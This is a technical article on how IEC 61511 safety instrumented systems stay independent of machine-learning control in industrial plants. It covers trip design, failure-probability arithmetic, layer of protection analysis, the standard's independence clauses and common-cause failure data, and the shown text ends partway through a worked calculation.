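# Independent safety instrumented systems behind machine-learning control in industrial plants

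## How a safety instrumented system works and where machine learning sits in a plant

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary control system, that shuts an industrial process down when a measured quantity, such as pressure or temperature, crosses a set limit. Refineries, chemical works, gas platforms, paper mills and non-nuclear power stations use them. The ordinary control system, which engineers call the basic process control system (BPCS), runs the plant from minute to minute. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2003 and revised it in 2016.

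Plants use machine learning mostly outside the safety instrumented system (SIS), in the equipment that runs, tunes and monitors the process. Engineers usually keep the SIS free of learned components, meaning controllers, detectors or advisers whose behaviour comes from training on data. This arrangement works only if the SIS is independent, meaning that a failure in the control system does not make a failure of the SIS more likely.

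### One safety function, from sensor to valve

In an example plant with a single pressure vessel, a learned controller reads the pressure from a transmitter (an instrument that measures a quantity and sends it as a signal) and adjusts a feed valve to hold the vessel near 80 bar. A separate high-pressure trip has its own transmitter, logic and shut-off valve in the feed line. If the pressure reaches 100 bar, the trip closes the shut-off valve within 5 seconds. A mechanical relief valve backs up both the controller and the trip. A spring holds it shut until the pressure reaches 110 bar, the vessel's design limit, and then it opens and releases the contents to a flare. The 100 bar and the 5 seconds come from IEC (2003), whose guidance on applying the standard uses an almost identical trip as a model. The other figures are invented for the example.

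The trip is one safety instrumented function (SIF), a single protective action against a single hazardous event. An SIS can carry out many SIFs, and several may share equipment. Each SIF runs from a sensor through a logic solver to a final element. The logic solver determines whether to act, and may consist of relays, fixed electronics or a programmable safety controller. In the example, it only compares one pressure with one limit. The final element acts on the process, and here it is the shut-off valve. During normal operation, the logic solver keeps a small solenoid valve energised, which supplies the air that holds the shut-off valve open against a spring. When the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve.

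Designers call this "de-energise to trip". It is useful because a severed cable or a dead power supply also closes the valve. The drawback is an occasional spurious trip, a shutdown without a real hazard, which interrupts production. Many designs therefore use three transmitters and act when any two agree, so one faulty transmitter can neither stop the plant nor prevent a trip.

A trip takes the process to its safe state, the condition in which the hazard cannot develop. For the vessel, that means a closed feed line. The safe state takes more thought to define for other processes, and the IEC wants the designer to specify which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, what the pumps and stirrers do, and in what sequence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), a reprint of the 2003 text of IEC 61511, notes that for some processes a safe state may exist only while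 something continues to control the process. After a trip, the SIS normally holds the process in its safe state until someone resets the system, so that the plant does not restart by itself as soon as the pressure drops.

### How much time the trip has

A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. In the process industries, many demands come from the control system, and IEC points out that the fault may lie in the sensor or the valve as easily as in the controller. The trip in the example therefore has its own transmitter. If the controller and the trip shared a transmitter and it began to read low, the controller would open the feed valve to raise the pressure, and the trip would not respond because it would receive the same false reading.

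Suppose the learned controller drives the feed valve wide open and the pressure climbs by 1 bar a second, reaching the trip point after 20 seconds and the design limit 10 seconds later. *Process Safety Time*, from the British equipment users' association EEMUA, defines process safety time as the time from the failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. That is 30 seconds here, but the trip has only the last 10 to act. The refining magazine PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), therefore splits process safety time into a time to trip and an available response time. Because nobody may be able to say when the original failure began, Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures process safety time from the trip point instead, which makes it 10 seconds in this example.

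The combined delays of the transmitter, the logic solver and the valve must be less than the 10 seconds available, leaving a margin. A common rule of thumb allows the function half of the available time, which the 5-second trip just meets. Dearden finds this rule somewhat arbitrary. He argues that the margin is needed because valves stick and sensors foul, which slows the function as it ages. A margin of half covers a slowdown of about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. He suggests assuming 0.5% a year for equipment with no reason to slow down and 2% for valves on clean duty, and keeps 7% as a starting assumption for services where crystals, corrosion or biological growth build up.

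Choosing the trip point involves the same kind of compromise. It must be above the normal operating range, or the plant will trip for no reason, and far enough below the hazard to allow for the system's response and the instrument's error.

### Putting a number on a device that is nearly always idle

A shut-off valve that has stood open for three years may have seized without any sign in the control room. Technicians therefore run proof tests, in which they operate the safety function to reveal faults that nothing else has detected. The interval between tests is used to calculate the main measure of a safety function, its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average probability that it fails when needed.

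The arithmetic is short for a function with a single channel. Let hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and let technicians test the function at intervals of T and find every fault. Just after a test the chance that the function is dead is zero. Just before the next one it has risen to about λT. The average is therefore

PFD ≈ λT / 2

as long as λT is small. If the vessel's trip suffers one hidden failure in a hundred years on average and the plant tests it every year, its PFD is 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands. If the plant tests it only at a major shutdown every three years, the figure is 0.015.

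IEC 61511 sorts such figures into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL):

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

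The vessel's trip reaches the SIL 2 band with yearly tests, but the same hardware drops to SIL 1 if it is tested every three years. A SIL applies to a whole safety function in its particular use. IEC states explicitly that a transmitter or logic solver has no SIL outside such a function, only a maximum SIL it can support.

The table applies when demands occur roughly once a year or less. For functions that have to act more often, the standard normally uses dangerous failures per hour instead. If a learned controller upset the vessel every few months, the table would no longer apply to the vessel's trip.

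A larger limitation is that the formula covers only random hardware failures, which can be modelled statistically. It leaves out what the standard calls systematic failures, such as a wrong limit in the specification or a software error. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the rate of these failures cannot be predicted because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. IEC therefore does not allow a PFD below 0.00001 for any single function, whatever the reliability calculation shows.

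### What layer of protection analysis does with the figures

A trip is one of several protection layers, which are safeguards that reduce the risk of a hazardous event and for which the plant claims credit. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst estimates how often an initiating event occurs, multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each layer between the event and the harm, and compares the product with the frequency the company will tolerate. IEC's *Functional safety* (2003), the part of the standard on choosing integrity levels, has an annex on the method and a worked example about a pressurised vessel. The revised edition (IEC, 2016) kept the annex.

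For the example plant, assume that pressure control fails once in ten years, that the relief valve fails to open once in a hundred demands, and that the company tolerates a burst vessel once in 100,000 years. Without the trip, the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. The trip has to make a burst 100 times rarer, so its PFD must be below 0.01, which means SIL 2. A PFD of 0.005 gives one burst in 200,000 years, which meets the target. A PFD of 0.015, with the three-year tests, gives one in about 67,000 years, which misses the target.

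This calculation leaves out the operator. A person who responds to an alarm can count as a layer of protection if there is enough time. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British safety regulator HSE, credits a low-integrity alarm function with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10. In the example, the pressure goes from normal to the trip point in 20 seconds, so it would be hard to justify any credit for a person who has to notice, understand and act in that time.

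The quality of the learned controller also counts for little. IEC 61511 does not let a plant assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in eleven years, so even an excellent controller gets hardly more credit than the once in ten years assumed here. This is a strength of the scheme, because a plant can show that the vessel is safe without having to prove that the neural network is.

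A relief valve is often enough to protect a vessel without a trip, and the IEC expects sound reasons from anyone who chooses instruments instead. But a relief valve works by releasing the vessel's contents. A plant therefore needs a trip where the flare cannot handle the flow, where a runaway reaction builds pressure faster than the valve can relieve it, or where the contents must not escape.

Multiplying risk reduction factors in this way assumes that the layers fail independently. IEC gives the example of an SIS that cuts risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two identical copies would not cut it by a factor of about ten million, because they share a technology, a specification, the people who program and maintain them, and exposure to the same frost and lightning. IEC prefers to pair the first system with a simple relay circuit that cuts risk by a factor of 130. Multiplying those factors gives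 about 430,000, though IEC expects the reduction in practice to be somewhat smaller even for this pair. A product of separate probabilities omits common cause failures, in which a single cause disables two layers, unless someone explicitly includes them.

### Where the learned components are

The best official survey of AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. It groups established and potential uses by plant level. At the lowest level, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. At the next level, models analyse control-system data for early signs of equipment trouble. Above that, they predict maintenance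 needs from stored plant data and give recommendations to operators. Large language models are mostly used higher still, in the business network. CISA's use of "artificial intelligence" includes fixed rule-based automation, such as a class of safety instrumented systems, which the narrower term "learned component" excludes.

A model's effect on the trip depends less on its level than on what happens to its output. An anomaly detector that reads a copy of the plant data changes nothing in the process by itself. If it misses a fault, the plant is no worse off than it would have been without the detector, unless people have stopped looking for faults themselves. An advisory model, such as one that recommends a lower feed rate, affects the process only if an operator accepts the recommendation. A closed-loop controller moves the feed valve directly, so a wrong output can become a demand on the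 trip within seconds. An optimiser acts indirectly, by changing another controller's target. If an optimiser raised the vessel's target from 80 to 95 bar to increase yield, the time from loss of control to trip would shrink from 20 seconds to 5. The trip's own 10 seconds would stay the same, but small control errors would set it off much more often.

These categories depend on what the model's output is connected to, not on the model itself. A detector whose alarm automatically closes a valve is acting, whatever its supplier calls it. CISA's examples are mostly of reading and advising, and a machine-learning controller that alone controls a vessel's pressure is a more ambitious use than most of them.

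Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, use a similar scale, borrowed from European aviation, that runs from assistance through collaboration to autonomous operation. They expect learned components inside a safety function only in rare cases, but they see a role for AI assistants in supporting work such as hazard analysis and sorting failure reports. These assistants don't control valves, but their mistakes could enter the assumptions engineers use to design the trip.

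In the example plant, the learned controller can be opaque provided that the trip does not depend on it. Two developments raise doubts about whether the trip will stay independent. The first is deliberate attack, which the failure rates behind a PFD don't cover because they describe accidental failures, while an attacker can choose when to disable the trip. In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders targeted and reached a plant's safety controllers. The second is the growing use of learned components to run the plant, as its people, data and equipment adapt to those components.

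## What IEC 61511 requires when it asks for independence

IEC 61511 has no single rule on independence, so a plant that wants to call its trip independent has to satisfy several clauses. Clauses 8 (hazard and risk assessment) and 9 (dividing risk reduction among the protection layers) limit what the plant may assume about its ordinary control system. Clause 11 (SIS design) covers separation and shared equipment.

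The 2003 text is openly available in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint. IEC sells the 2016 text, but Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, reads out and discusses its clauses in a podcast. The host, Ed Marszal, has contributed since 1994 to ISA 84, the International Society of Automation committee that works on the standard in the United States. None of the clauses discussed below mentions machine learning, so applying them to learned controllers and detectors is an inference from the wording, not an official interpretation.

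### Separate "to the extent that"

Clause 11.2.4 contains the central rule, whose wording changed between editions. Under the 2003 edition, a plant that did not intend to qualify its BPCS to the standard had to design the BPCS to be separate and independent. The 2016 edition applies the requirement to the SIS instead, which the designer must keep separate from and independent of the BPCS "to the extent that" sharing or contact between the two does not weaken the SIS's safety integrity.

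The newer wording suits a plant with a learned controller. Engineers often change control systems, and they may retrain a learned controller even more often. If the requirement applies to the SIS, its designer can't rely on the controller behaving as it did at the time of the design review, so the trip has to work whatever the controller does.

The phrase "to the extent that" means that compliance depends on a design's effects rather than on a particular layout. In the Kenexis episode on this clause, Marszal jokes that the committee starts weakening the requirement before the sentence is over. Two notes, both already present in 2003, loosen it further. The BPCS and the SIS may exchange operating information if this does not compromise functional safety. The BPCS may also use SIS devices if the plant can demonstrate that a BPCS failure does not compromise the safety function.

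A plant could avoid the clause by qualifying its BPCS to IEC 61511. Marszal sees virtually no reason to do so, since every set point change would then need formal approval and paperwork. Each retraining of a learned controller would presumably need the same approval and paperwork.

Clause 11.2.2 covers the reverse case, in which engineers put functions that are not SIFs inside the SIS. A common example is an alarm that warns when a shut-off valve's position does not match its command. Engineers often wire the valve's limit switch to the safety controller and generate the alarm there, although the alarm is not part of a SIF. Any hardware or software used for such a function counts as part of the SIS if it can harm a SIF, and it has to meet the highest SIL among the SIFs it can affect.

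A supplier might offer a learned model that predicts valve sticking and runs on the vessel's safety controller. If the model could delay or halt the trip logic, the plant would have to design and test it to SIL 2, like the trip. A model on a separate computer that only receives data avoids this requirement. A note in the 2003 edition explains that adequate independence means that neither a failure of the non-safety function nor programming access to its software can cause a dangerous failure of the SIF. The condition on programming access is the harder one to meet for a model that someone reloads every few months.

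### Devices that control and safety share

Clause 11.2.10 limits when a SIF and an ordinary control function can share a device. The 2003 edition banned sharing if the device's failure would upset the control function and so create a demand on the SIF. The 2016 edition bans it if one failure may both create that demand and cause a dangerous failure of the SIF. Both editions allow an exception if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

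The 2016 test is narrower than the 2003 rule. Suppose a trip acts when any two of its three transmitters agree, and the learned controller also uses one of them. If that transmitter reads low, the controller opens the feed valve and creates a demand on the trip, so the 2003 rule would apply. But the other two transmitters can still trip the plant, so on a plain reading the 2016 rule would not apply.

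With a single shared transmitter, both versions apply, because one false low reading creates the demand and also keeps the trip from activating. Only the relief valve would then be left, so if this happened once in a hundred years, the vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years, ten times the frequency the company tolerates. Likewise, if the control valve sticks open and the trip relies on the same valve to close, nothing stops the flow.

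Learned controllers often use many inputs, so it is tempting to give them data from the SIS transmitters too. Sending the controller a one-way copy of the signal prevents the controller's faults from affecting the trip, but doesn't protect against a fault in the transmitter. The clause requires an analysis but doesn't specify a method. Marszal proposes that the plant prove its case numerically with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an event.

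Some plants use learned models to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly. If the trip acted on such an estimate, the model would be part of the SIF, and the whole standard would apply to it.

### How much credit ordinary control can earn

Under Clause 8.2.2, a plant may not assume that its BPCS fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in eleven years. Most companies round this to once in ten years.

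Marszal explains the number in Kenexis' episode on clause 8. IEC 61511 covers safety functions that act continuously as well as those that act only on demand. For continuous functions, the SIL 1 band begins at 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. Anyone who claims a better figure for a control loop is in effect claiming a SIL 1 safety function, and has to do the work SIL 1 requires. IEC's guidance on the 2016 edition adds that, without the standard's management system, the plant has too little protection against systematic failures to support a lower rate.

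According to Marszal, engineers complain about this clause more than any other, and he concedes that they have a point. At the assumed rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten loop failures a year, which is more than most plants have. He still defends the figure because operators can switch a loop to manual, and engineers can alter it, without the formal review that a change to an SIS needs. Hardware failure rates do not include the mistakes people make this way.

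For a learned controller, the clause sets a minimum failure rate, so a plant can't claim that an excellent neural network fails only once in a century, but it still can't assume that a poor one fails only once in ten years. If the controller in the example failed dangerously once every two years, perhaps because the feedstock had drifted away from its training data, the vessel would burst about once in 40,000 years even with the yearly-tested trip. To get back to once in 100,000 years, the trip would need a PFD of 0.002, which means a test about every five months. The plant therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often the controller's failures will require the trip to act.

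Clauses 9.3.2 and 9.3.3 deal with the other use of the BPCS, as a protection layer that might, for example, cut the feed when a pressure looks wrong. The plant may credit such a layer with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. To claim a higher factor, it must design and manage the BPCS to IEC 61511. The 2003 edition was almost the same, except that the factor had to be below 10.

The cap matters most for learned detectors, because a credit of 10 can save a plant a lot of money. In the example, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, which requires yearly tests. Suppose the plant installs a learned anomaly detector that closes the feed valve when it recognises the start of a pressure excursion, and claims a factor of 10 for it. The trip then only has to provide the other factor of 10, which SIL 1 covers. On paper, the detector and a trip tested every three years would bring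 the burst frequency down to about once in 670,000 years. If the detector didn't actually reduce the risk, the true figure would still be once in 67,000 years, and the plant would have given up its yearly tests without getting the risk reduction meant to replace them.

A supplier probably could not avoid the cap by arguing that the detector is not part of the BPCS. IEC's 2016 definition of a BPCS covers systems that respond to signals from the process and produce outputs that keep it running as desired, without performing a SIF, and the notes to the definition include monitoring and alarms. A detector that cuts the feed fits this definition well. Even if it didn't, SIL 1 begins above a risk reduction factor of 10, so an instrumented safety function with a higher claimed factor would fall under the standard anyway.

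The factor of 10 is a maximum, and the detector must meet certain conditions to be credited with it. In the Kenexis episode on clause 9, Marszal says any credited layer must be specific to the hazard, independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, auditable, tested, secure against tampering, and subject to change control. IEC's guidance adds a written functional specification and a justification based on reliability analysis or records of earlier use.

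For a learned detector, this means showing that the detector and the valve it commands fail in no more than one in ten real demands from this hazard. A supplier's accuracy figure for all kinds of anomaly doesn't show that. A good record of quiet operation doesn't either, because the event may never have occurred during that time. In January 2025 the ISA 84 committee was still discussing a separate standard, ISA 84.91.03, with requirements for documenting and testing protection layers in this lower class.

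### How many such layers a plant may count

The 2003 edition did not limit the number of BPCS layers a plant could claim. In principle, a plant could multiply several risk reduction factors of just under 10, provided that it could defend the layers as independent. Clause 9.3.4 of the 2016 edition allows a plant to claim at most one BPCS protection layer if a BPCS failure starts the sequence of events, and at most two if something else starts it.

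Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which burning gas heats a liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The control system can raise an alarm on tube temperature so that an operator acts, or it can automatically turn the burners down to their lowest stable flame. If a failed pump stopped the flow, and an operator controls that pump by a switch in the field, the plant may count both responses. If the flow controller stopped the flow, the plant may count only one. The automatic response would probably not qualify, since it normally relies on the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

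In the vessel example, the learned controller starts the sequence, so the limit is one. If a supplier offered two learned detectors, one for valve trouble and one for unusual pressure patterns, the plant could still count only one of them, however well both performed in trials.

Clause 9.3.5 adds that each credited layer must be separate and independent enough from the initiating source and the other BPCS layers to support the risk reduction claimed for it. Its notes list what the plant may need to examine: processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, application programs, program databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools. Marszal's rule of thumb is that layers should share only the central processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices. His fault tree calculations indicate that two such layers can together reduce risk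 by a factor of 100, but not by 1,000.

A detector that reads a copy of the controller's data would usually fail this test. It gets its pressure reading from the controller's transmitter, so it can't detect a transmitter error unless other measurements reveal it. Another note to the clause excludes a hot backup controller, a standby unit that takes over when the first one fails, because both units share parts such as the backplane and the firmware. It seems to follow that a second copy of the same trained model isn't an independent layer either, since both copies would make the same mistake on the same input.

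### Assessing common causes

Clause 9.4 requires the plant to assess the protection layers as a whole and confirm that common cause, common mode and dependent failures are sufficiently unlikely compared with the overall integrity that the layers must provide. In a common mode failure, several devices fail in the same way. Dependent failures include those in which one device's failure causes another to fail. The assessment covers failures that link two protection layers or link a layer with the BPCS.

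The assessment must consider the independence of the protection layers, their diversity, the physical separation between them, and common causes of failure. Some of these causes come from the process. Solids that plug a relief valve may also plug the pressure connection of an SIS sensor, and separate connections for two transmitters don't help much if the same dirty fluid reaches both. The 2003 edition, where the clause is numbered 9.5, already had the relief valve example. The 2016 edition added a note on operator screens, networks and bypass arrangements as possible common causes.

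The standard gives no number for "sufficiently low", and a qualitative judgement is normally enough. The 2016 edition added an exception for cases where the SIS and any BPCS layers together have to reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10,000. The plant must first reconsider the process, for example by holding less of the hazardous material. If it still needs a reduction that large, it must carry out a quantitative assessment that accounts for dependencies and common causes. The example vessel is far below this threshold, so its owner could rely on a reasoned discussion instead.

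IEC's lists include programs, databases and engineering tools. For learned components, the training data and the software that builds and loads the model belong in the same category. If one team trained both the controller and the detector on the same three years of plant history, neither was trained on conditions absent from those years. If engineers also used that history to set the trip point, the SIS may have the same gap. The clause's wording is broad enough to include these causes, though it doesn't name them.

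### What the standard does not demand

IEC 61511 does not require a hardwired SIS. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic technology, and most of its software requirements would be pointless if the logic solver had to consist of relays. A company that insists on a hardwired trip behind a learned controller goes beyond the standard. The standard comes closest to a hardwired rule in clause 11.2.8, which in the 2003 text requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that acts on the final elements independently of the logic solver, unless the designer specifies otherwise.

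It doesn't require a physical gap either. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group named after the general functional safety standard IEC 61508, distinguishes four arrangements of the control and safety logic:

| Arrangement | What stays separate | What control and safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Logic solvers, input and output modules, networks, workstations and engineering software | Nothing in the logic equipment |
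| Interfaced | As above | A simple data link |
| Integrated | Logic solvers, input and output modules | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation |
| Common | Input and output modules, and in some designs the processors | The logic solver, and sometimes the rack |

All four arrangements can carry third-party certification. In 2017, the Association described the air-gapped arrangement as a legacy concept, integrated systems as increasingly prevalent, and common systems as still few. It considers separation self-evident in the first two of the four arrangements but says plants need to demonstrate it in the other two. In an integrated or common system, one supplier may build both sides, and one team may engineer and maintain them. Sharing people and tools in this way can reintroduce the common causes of failure that separate hardware removes. The guide recommends separate documents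 and test procedures and, preferably, separate engineers.

It also points out that a plant with a separate SIS can change its BPCS freely, has less to analyse, and can more easily validate the SIS and control access to it. The freedom to change the BPCS is particularly useful with a learned controller, because the plant can retrain it without reopening the design of the trip. But retraining can alter the nature or frequency of demands on the SIS, and a note in the standard's clause on modifications suggests reviewing BPCS changes for this effect.

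The SIS and the BPCS also normally exchange data, mostly from the SIS to the BPCS so that operators can see what the safety system is doing. Kenexis notes that two signals routinely go the other way: resets, which allow the plant to restart after a trip, and bypasses, which suspend a safety function during testing or repair. A bypass set by mistake disables the function, so the standard requires the plant to confirm that the SIS has received the correct information, and mentions restricting which SIS variables the BPCS can write to. The standard does not ban a learned component from sending resets or bypasses, but a plant that let an optimiser request bypasses would find it hard to show that a wrong request could do no harm.

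### The security risk assessment

The clauses above are mostly about accidental failure. In 2016 IEC added clause 8.2.4, which requires a security risk assessment to identify the vulnerabilities of the SIS. It has six outputs:

- a description of the devices covered, which may include the SIS, the BPCS and anything else connected to the SIS
- a description of the threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, including intentional attacks on hardware and programs
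- the possible consequences of a security event and their likelihood
- consideration of the phases from design through operation to maintenance
- the requirements for additional risk reduction
- the measures taken to reduce or remove the threats, or references to them

The notes refer to other documents for the method, mainly the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. They also allow the plant to include the work in a wider assessment of its automation. Marszal considers the wider assessment essential because an attack on the SIS alone usually causes no accident; an intruder would also have to create the dangerous condition, typically through the BPCS. A learned controller therefore belongs in the assessment even if it has no connection to the trip.

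Marszal promotes his own method, which he set out in a book with a colleague at Kenexis. The team reviews the plant's existing hazard study and checks, for each sequence of events, whether an attacker could remotely cause the initiating event and defeat every layer of protection. In the example, both the controller and a programmable trip could be open to attack, but a spring-loaded relief valve is not, so a remote attack alone can't complete the sequence. For a sequence without such a barrier, he suggests adding a mechanical or non-programmable safeguard, or strengthening security in proportion to the harm. He has a commercial interest in the method, but the reasoning is simple enough for plant staff to check against their own hazard study.

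Clause 8.2.4 requires the security assessment to produce findings and requirements but sets no target for them. A SIF has to reach a stated PFD, whereas the plant largely judges for itself whether the assessment's findings and requirements are adequate.

### Legal standing and the next edition

IEC publishes its standards, including IEC 61511, as recommendations for international use, and the text of IEC 61511 gives precedence to national, state or local regulations on process safety. A plant is bound by the standard's "shall" statements only when a regulator, a contract or the company's own policy requires it to follow them.

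The US version of IEC 61511, ISA-84.00.01-2004, differed from the international text by a "grandfather clause" for older systems (Primatech, *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*). The federal process safety management rule for highly hazardous chemicals requires employers to document that their equipment complies with recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices. The rule does not name IEC 61511, but following the standard is one way to show compliance.

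The European standards bodies adopted the 2016 text as EN 61511-1:2017. The British edition, BS EN 61511-1:2017+A1:2017, is identical to the international text with its first amendment. European standards are voluntary unless legislation makes them compulsory. The EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents requires operators to take all necessary measures but does not prescribe this standard. British law also sets general duties, and inspectors use recognised standards as a benchmark for what those duties require.

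IEC published the amended text, edition 2.1, in August 2017, and Marszal was still teaching the 2016 clauses as current practice in mid-2025. As of October 2026, it is uncertain when a third edition will replace them and whether it will cover machine-learning components.

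## How independence differs from separation and diversity, and how it is measured

IEC 61511 calls for plants to consider the separation, diversity and independence of their protection layers, often in the same clause. Separation and diversity are properties of the equipment, so an inspector can check them against drawings and purchase orders. Independence concerns the probability that layers will fail together, which can happen even when they look thoroughly separate and diverse. Engineers can only estimate this probability.

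### Three properties that need not go together

Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines failures A and B as dependent when the probability that both occur differs from P(A) × P(B), the product of their separate probabilities. This definition also includes layers that fail together less often than independent layers would, but those only make a plant safer than calculated.

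Separation means dividing equipment physically or logically, for example into different cabinets, cables or processors. Diversity means performing the same function in different ways. These can be different physical methods, such as measuring the level in a tank with both a float and a pressure gauge, or different designs of the same kind of device.

Suppose the example vessel's control program and its trip run on two controllers of the same model, in different rooms with different power supplies. Both controllers have a firmware fault that freezes their outputs 400 days after start-up, and technicians started them on the same day. The controllers are separate, but they fail within minutes of each other.

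Diversity can fail in a similar way. Two pressure transmitters may come from different makers and use different sensing elements but connect to the vessel through the same narrow pipe. If solids plug the pipe, both keep showing the pressure trapped behind the plug. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance warns about a milder version of this problem. A pressure controller and a high-pressure trip must both measure pressure, which limits the choice of instruments. Buying from two manufacturers adds some diversity, but it may help little if both instruments connect to the process in the same way.

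Layers can also be independent with little separation. If the cables of the controller and the trip run in one tray, a falling beam can cut both. The controller can then no longer operate its feed valve, but the trip still works because its shut-off valve closes when it loses power. The guidance allows shared trays, and suggests fire protection for them where a safety function needs power.

Two identical transmitters on separate connections to a clean, dry gas are nearly independent, though not diverse, if they fail only from random wear. The guidance accepts identical equipment on both sides up to SIL 3 if the designer considers the common causes of failure and makes them less likely. According to the guidance, identical equipment also has an advantage, because technicians make fewer mistakes with equipment they know. Adding an unfamiliar device for diversity may introduce new maintenance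 errors.

None of the three properties guarantees that a layer can do the job alone. The guidance gives the example of a pressure trip backed up by a level trip on the same vessel. The level trip measures a different variable with different equipment, but by the time the level is high enough to activate it, the pressure may already have exceeded the vessel's limit.

### When the probabilities may be multiplied

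For any two failures, the probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Layer of protection analysis uses the trip's ordinary probability of failure on demand (PFD) in place of the probability that the trip fails given that the controller has just failed. This is correct only if the two probabilities are equal. If a relief valve is the third layer, its PFD must also equal the probability that it fails given that both the controller and the trip have failed.

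The condition can fail even when the layers share nothing. The example trip's PFD rises from zero just after a test to 0.01 a year later, just before the next one, and 0.005 is the average. If technicians test the trip every April and the controller fails mostly in February, perhaps because cold weather changes the feed, the chance that the trip will not work when needed is about 0.008. If staff notice the pattern, they can correct this by moving the test to January.

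Most dependence has a more tangible source. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) divides it into a root cause, which makes a device fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes other devices to the same cause. For example, sand in a pipe is a root cause, and two similar valves in that pipe are coupled. A plant can remove the root cause by installing a sand filter, or remove the coupling by moving one valve.

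A case from their study shows how easily engineers miss a coupling. During a shutdown at one facility, several emergency valves closed too slowly. Because there was a fire at the time, staff investigated the fault instead of just logging it. They found that the valves shared a hydraulic power unit and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues would ideally treat such a unit as a shared component, with its own failure rate in the calculation. They reserve the term "common cause" for failures of separate devices from the same influence.

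### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is the usual way to quantify common-cause failures. It splits a device's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ for failures that affect only that device and βλ for failures that also disable its twin. If β is 5%, one failure in twenty disables both devices.

The effect is large. Suppose the plant adds a second, identical trip to the vessel, and either trip can stop the feed. If the two failed independently, both would be dead at time t after a test with a probability of about (λt)², which averages to (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. With common causes, the formula becomes

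PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

For the example trip, λ is one hidden failure in a hundred years and T is one year. Without common-cause failures, the pair would have a PFD of 0.000033, which is 150 times lower than that of a single trip. A β of 5% raises the pair's PFD to 0.00028, only 18 times lower than a single trip's. A β of 15% raises it to 0.00077, about 6.5 times lower. In both cases, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures, so adding a third identical trip would reduce it little.

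Engineers have long used low values of β. In the blog post *Typical Common Cause?*, a practitioner confirms that 2 to 5% is customary for safety instrumented systems but questions whether those values are right. According to Hauge and colleagues, the figures used in the petroleum industry came mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear power plants. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, includes a checklist for estimating β.

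To get field data, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, together with plant staff. They looked for dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had missed. They counted a common cause event when similar devices failed from the same root cause and the failures came to light in the same round of testing, or at the same time in operation. The resulting values were two to four times the ones in the industry's 2013 handbook:

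| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, failures in common cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Relief valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The new β values are lower than the raw counts suggest. For transmitters, the raw count is 32 of 112 failures, or 29%, about twice the β of 15%. This is probably because β describes a particular pair of devices, whereas the counts include any failures with the same cause among similar devices on an installation, even devices that do not back each other up.

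The next edition of the handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated its β values using this study. The evidence is far better than expert judgement but still limited. Six installations yielded only 44 fire damper failures, and the number of common cause events varied widely between sites, with some having none for certain kinds of equipment. Hauge and colleagues therefore treat their values as a starting point, which a plant should adjust with checklists for its own equipment and conditions.

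A more serious limitation for a learned controller is that the study compares only components of the same type, valves with valves and transmitters with transmitters. It leaves out logic solvers because the installations did not tag those components separately and there were few failures. It gives no β for a neural network paired with a pressure trip, so any figure for that pair is an assumption.

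### A shared cause in the example plant

IEC 61511 does not let a plant assume a rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for its basic process control system (BPCS). At that rate, the learned controller would fail dangerously 0.0876 times a year. If the trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 and there is no relief valve, the pressure would exceed the vessel's design limit 0.0876 × 0.005 = 0.00044 times a year, or about once in 2,300 years.

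Now assume that 2% of controller failures also disable the trip. In the other 98%, the trip fails with its ordinary probability. The frequency becomes

0.0876 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.0022 a year

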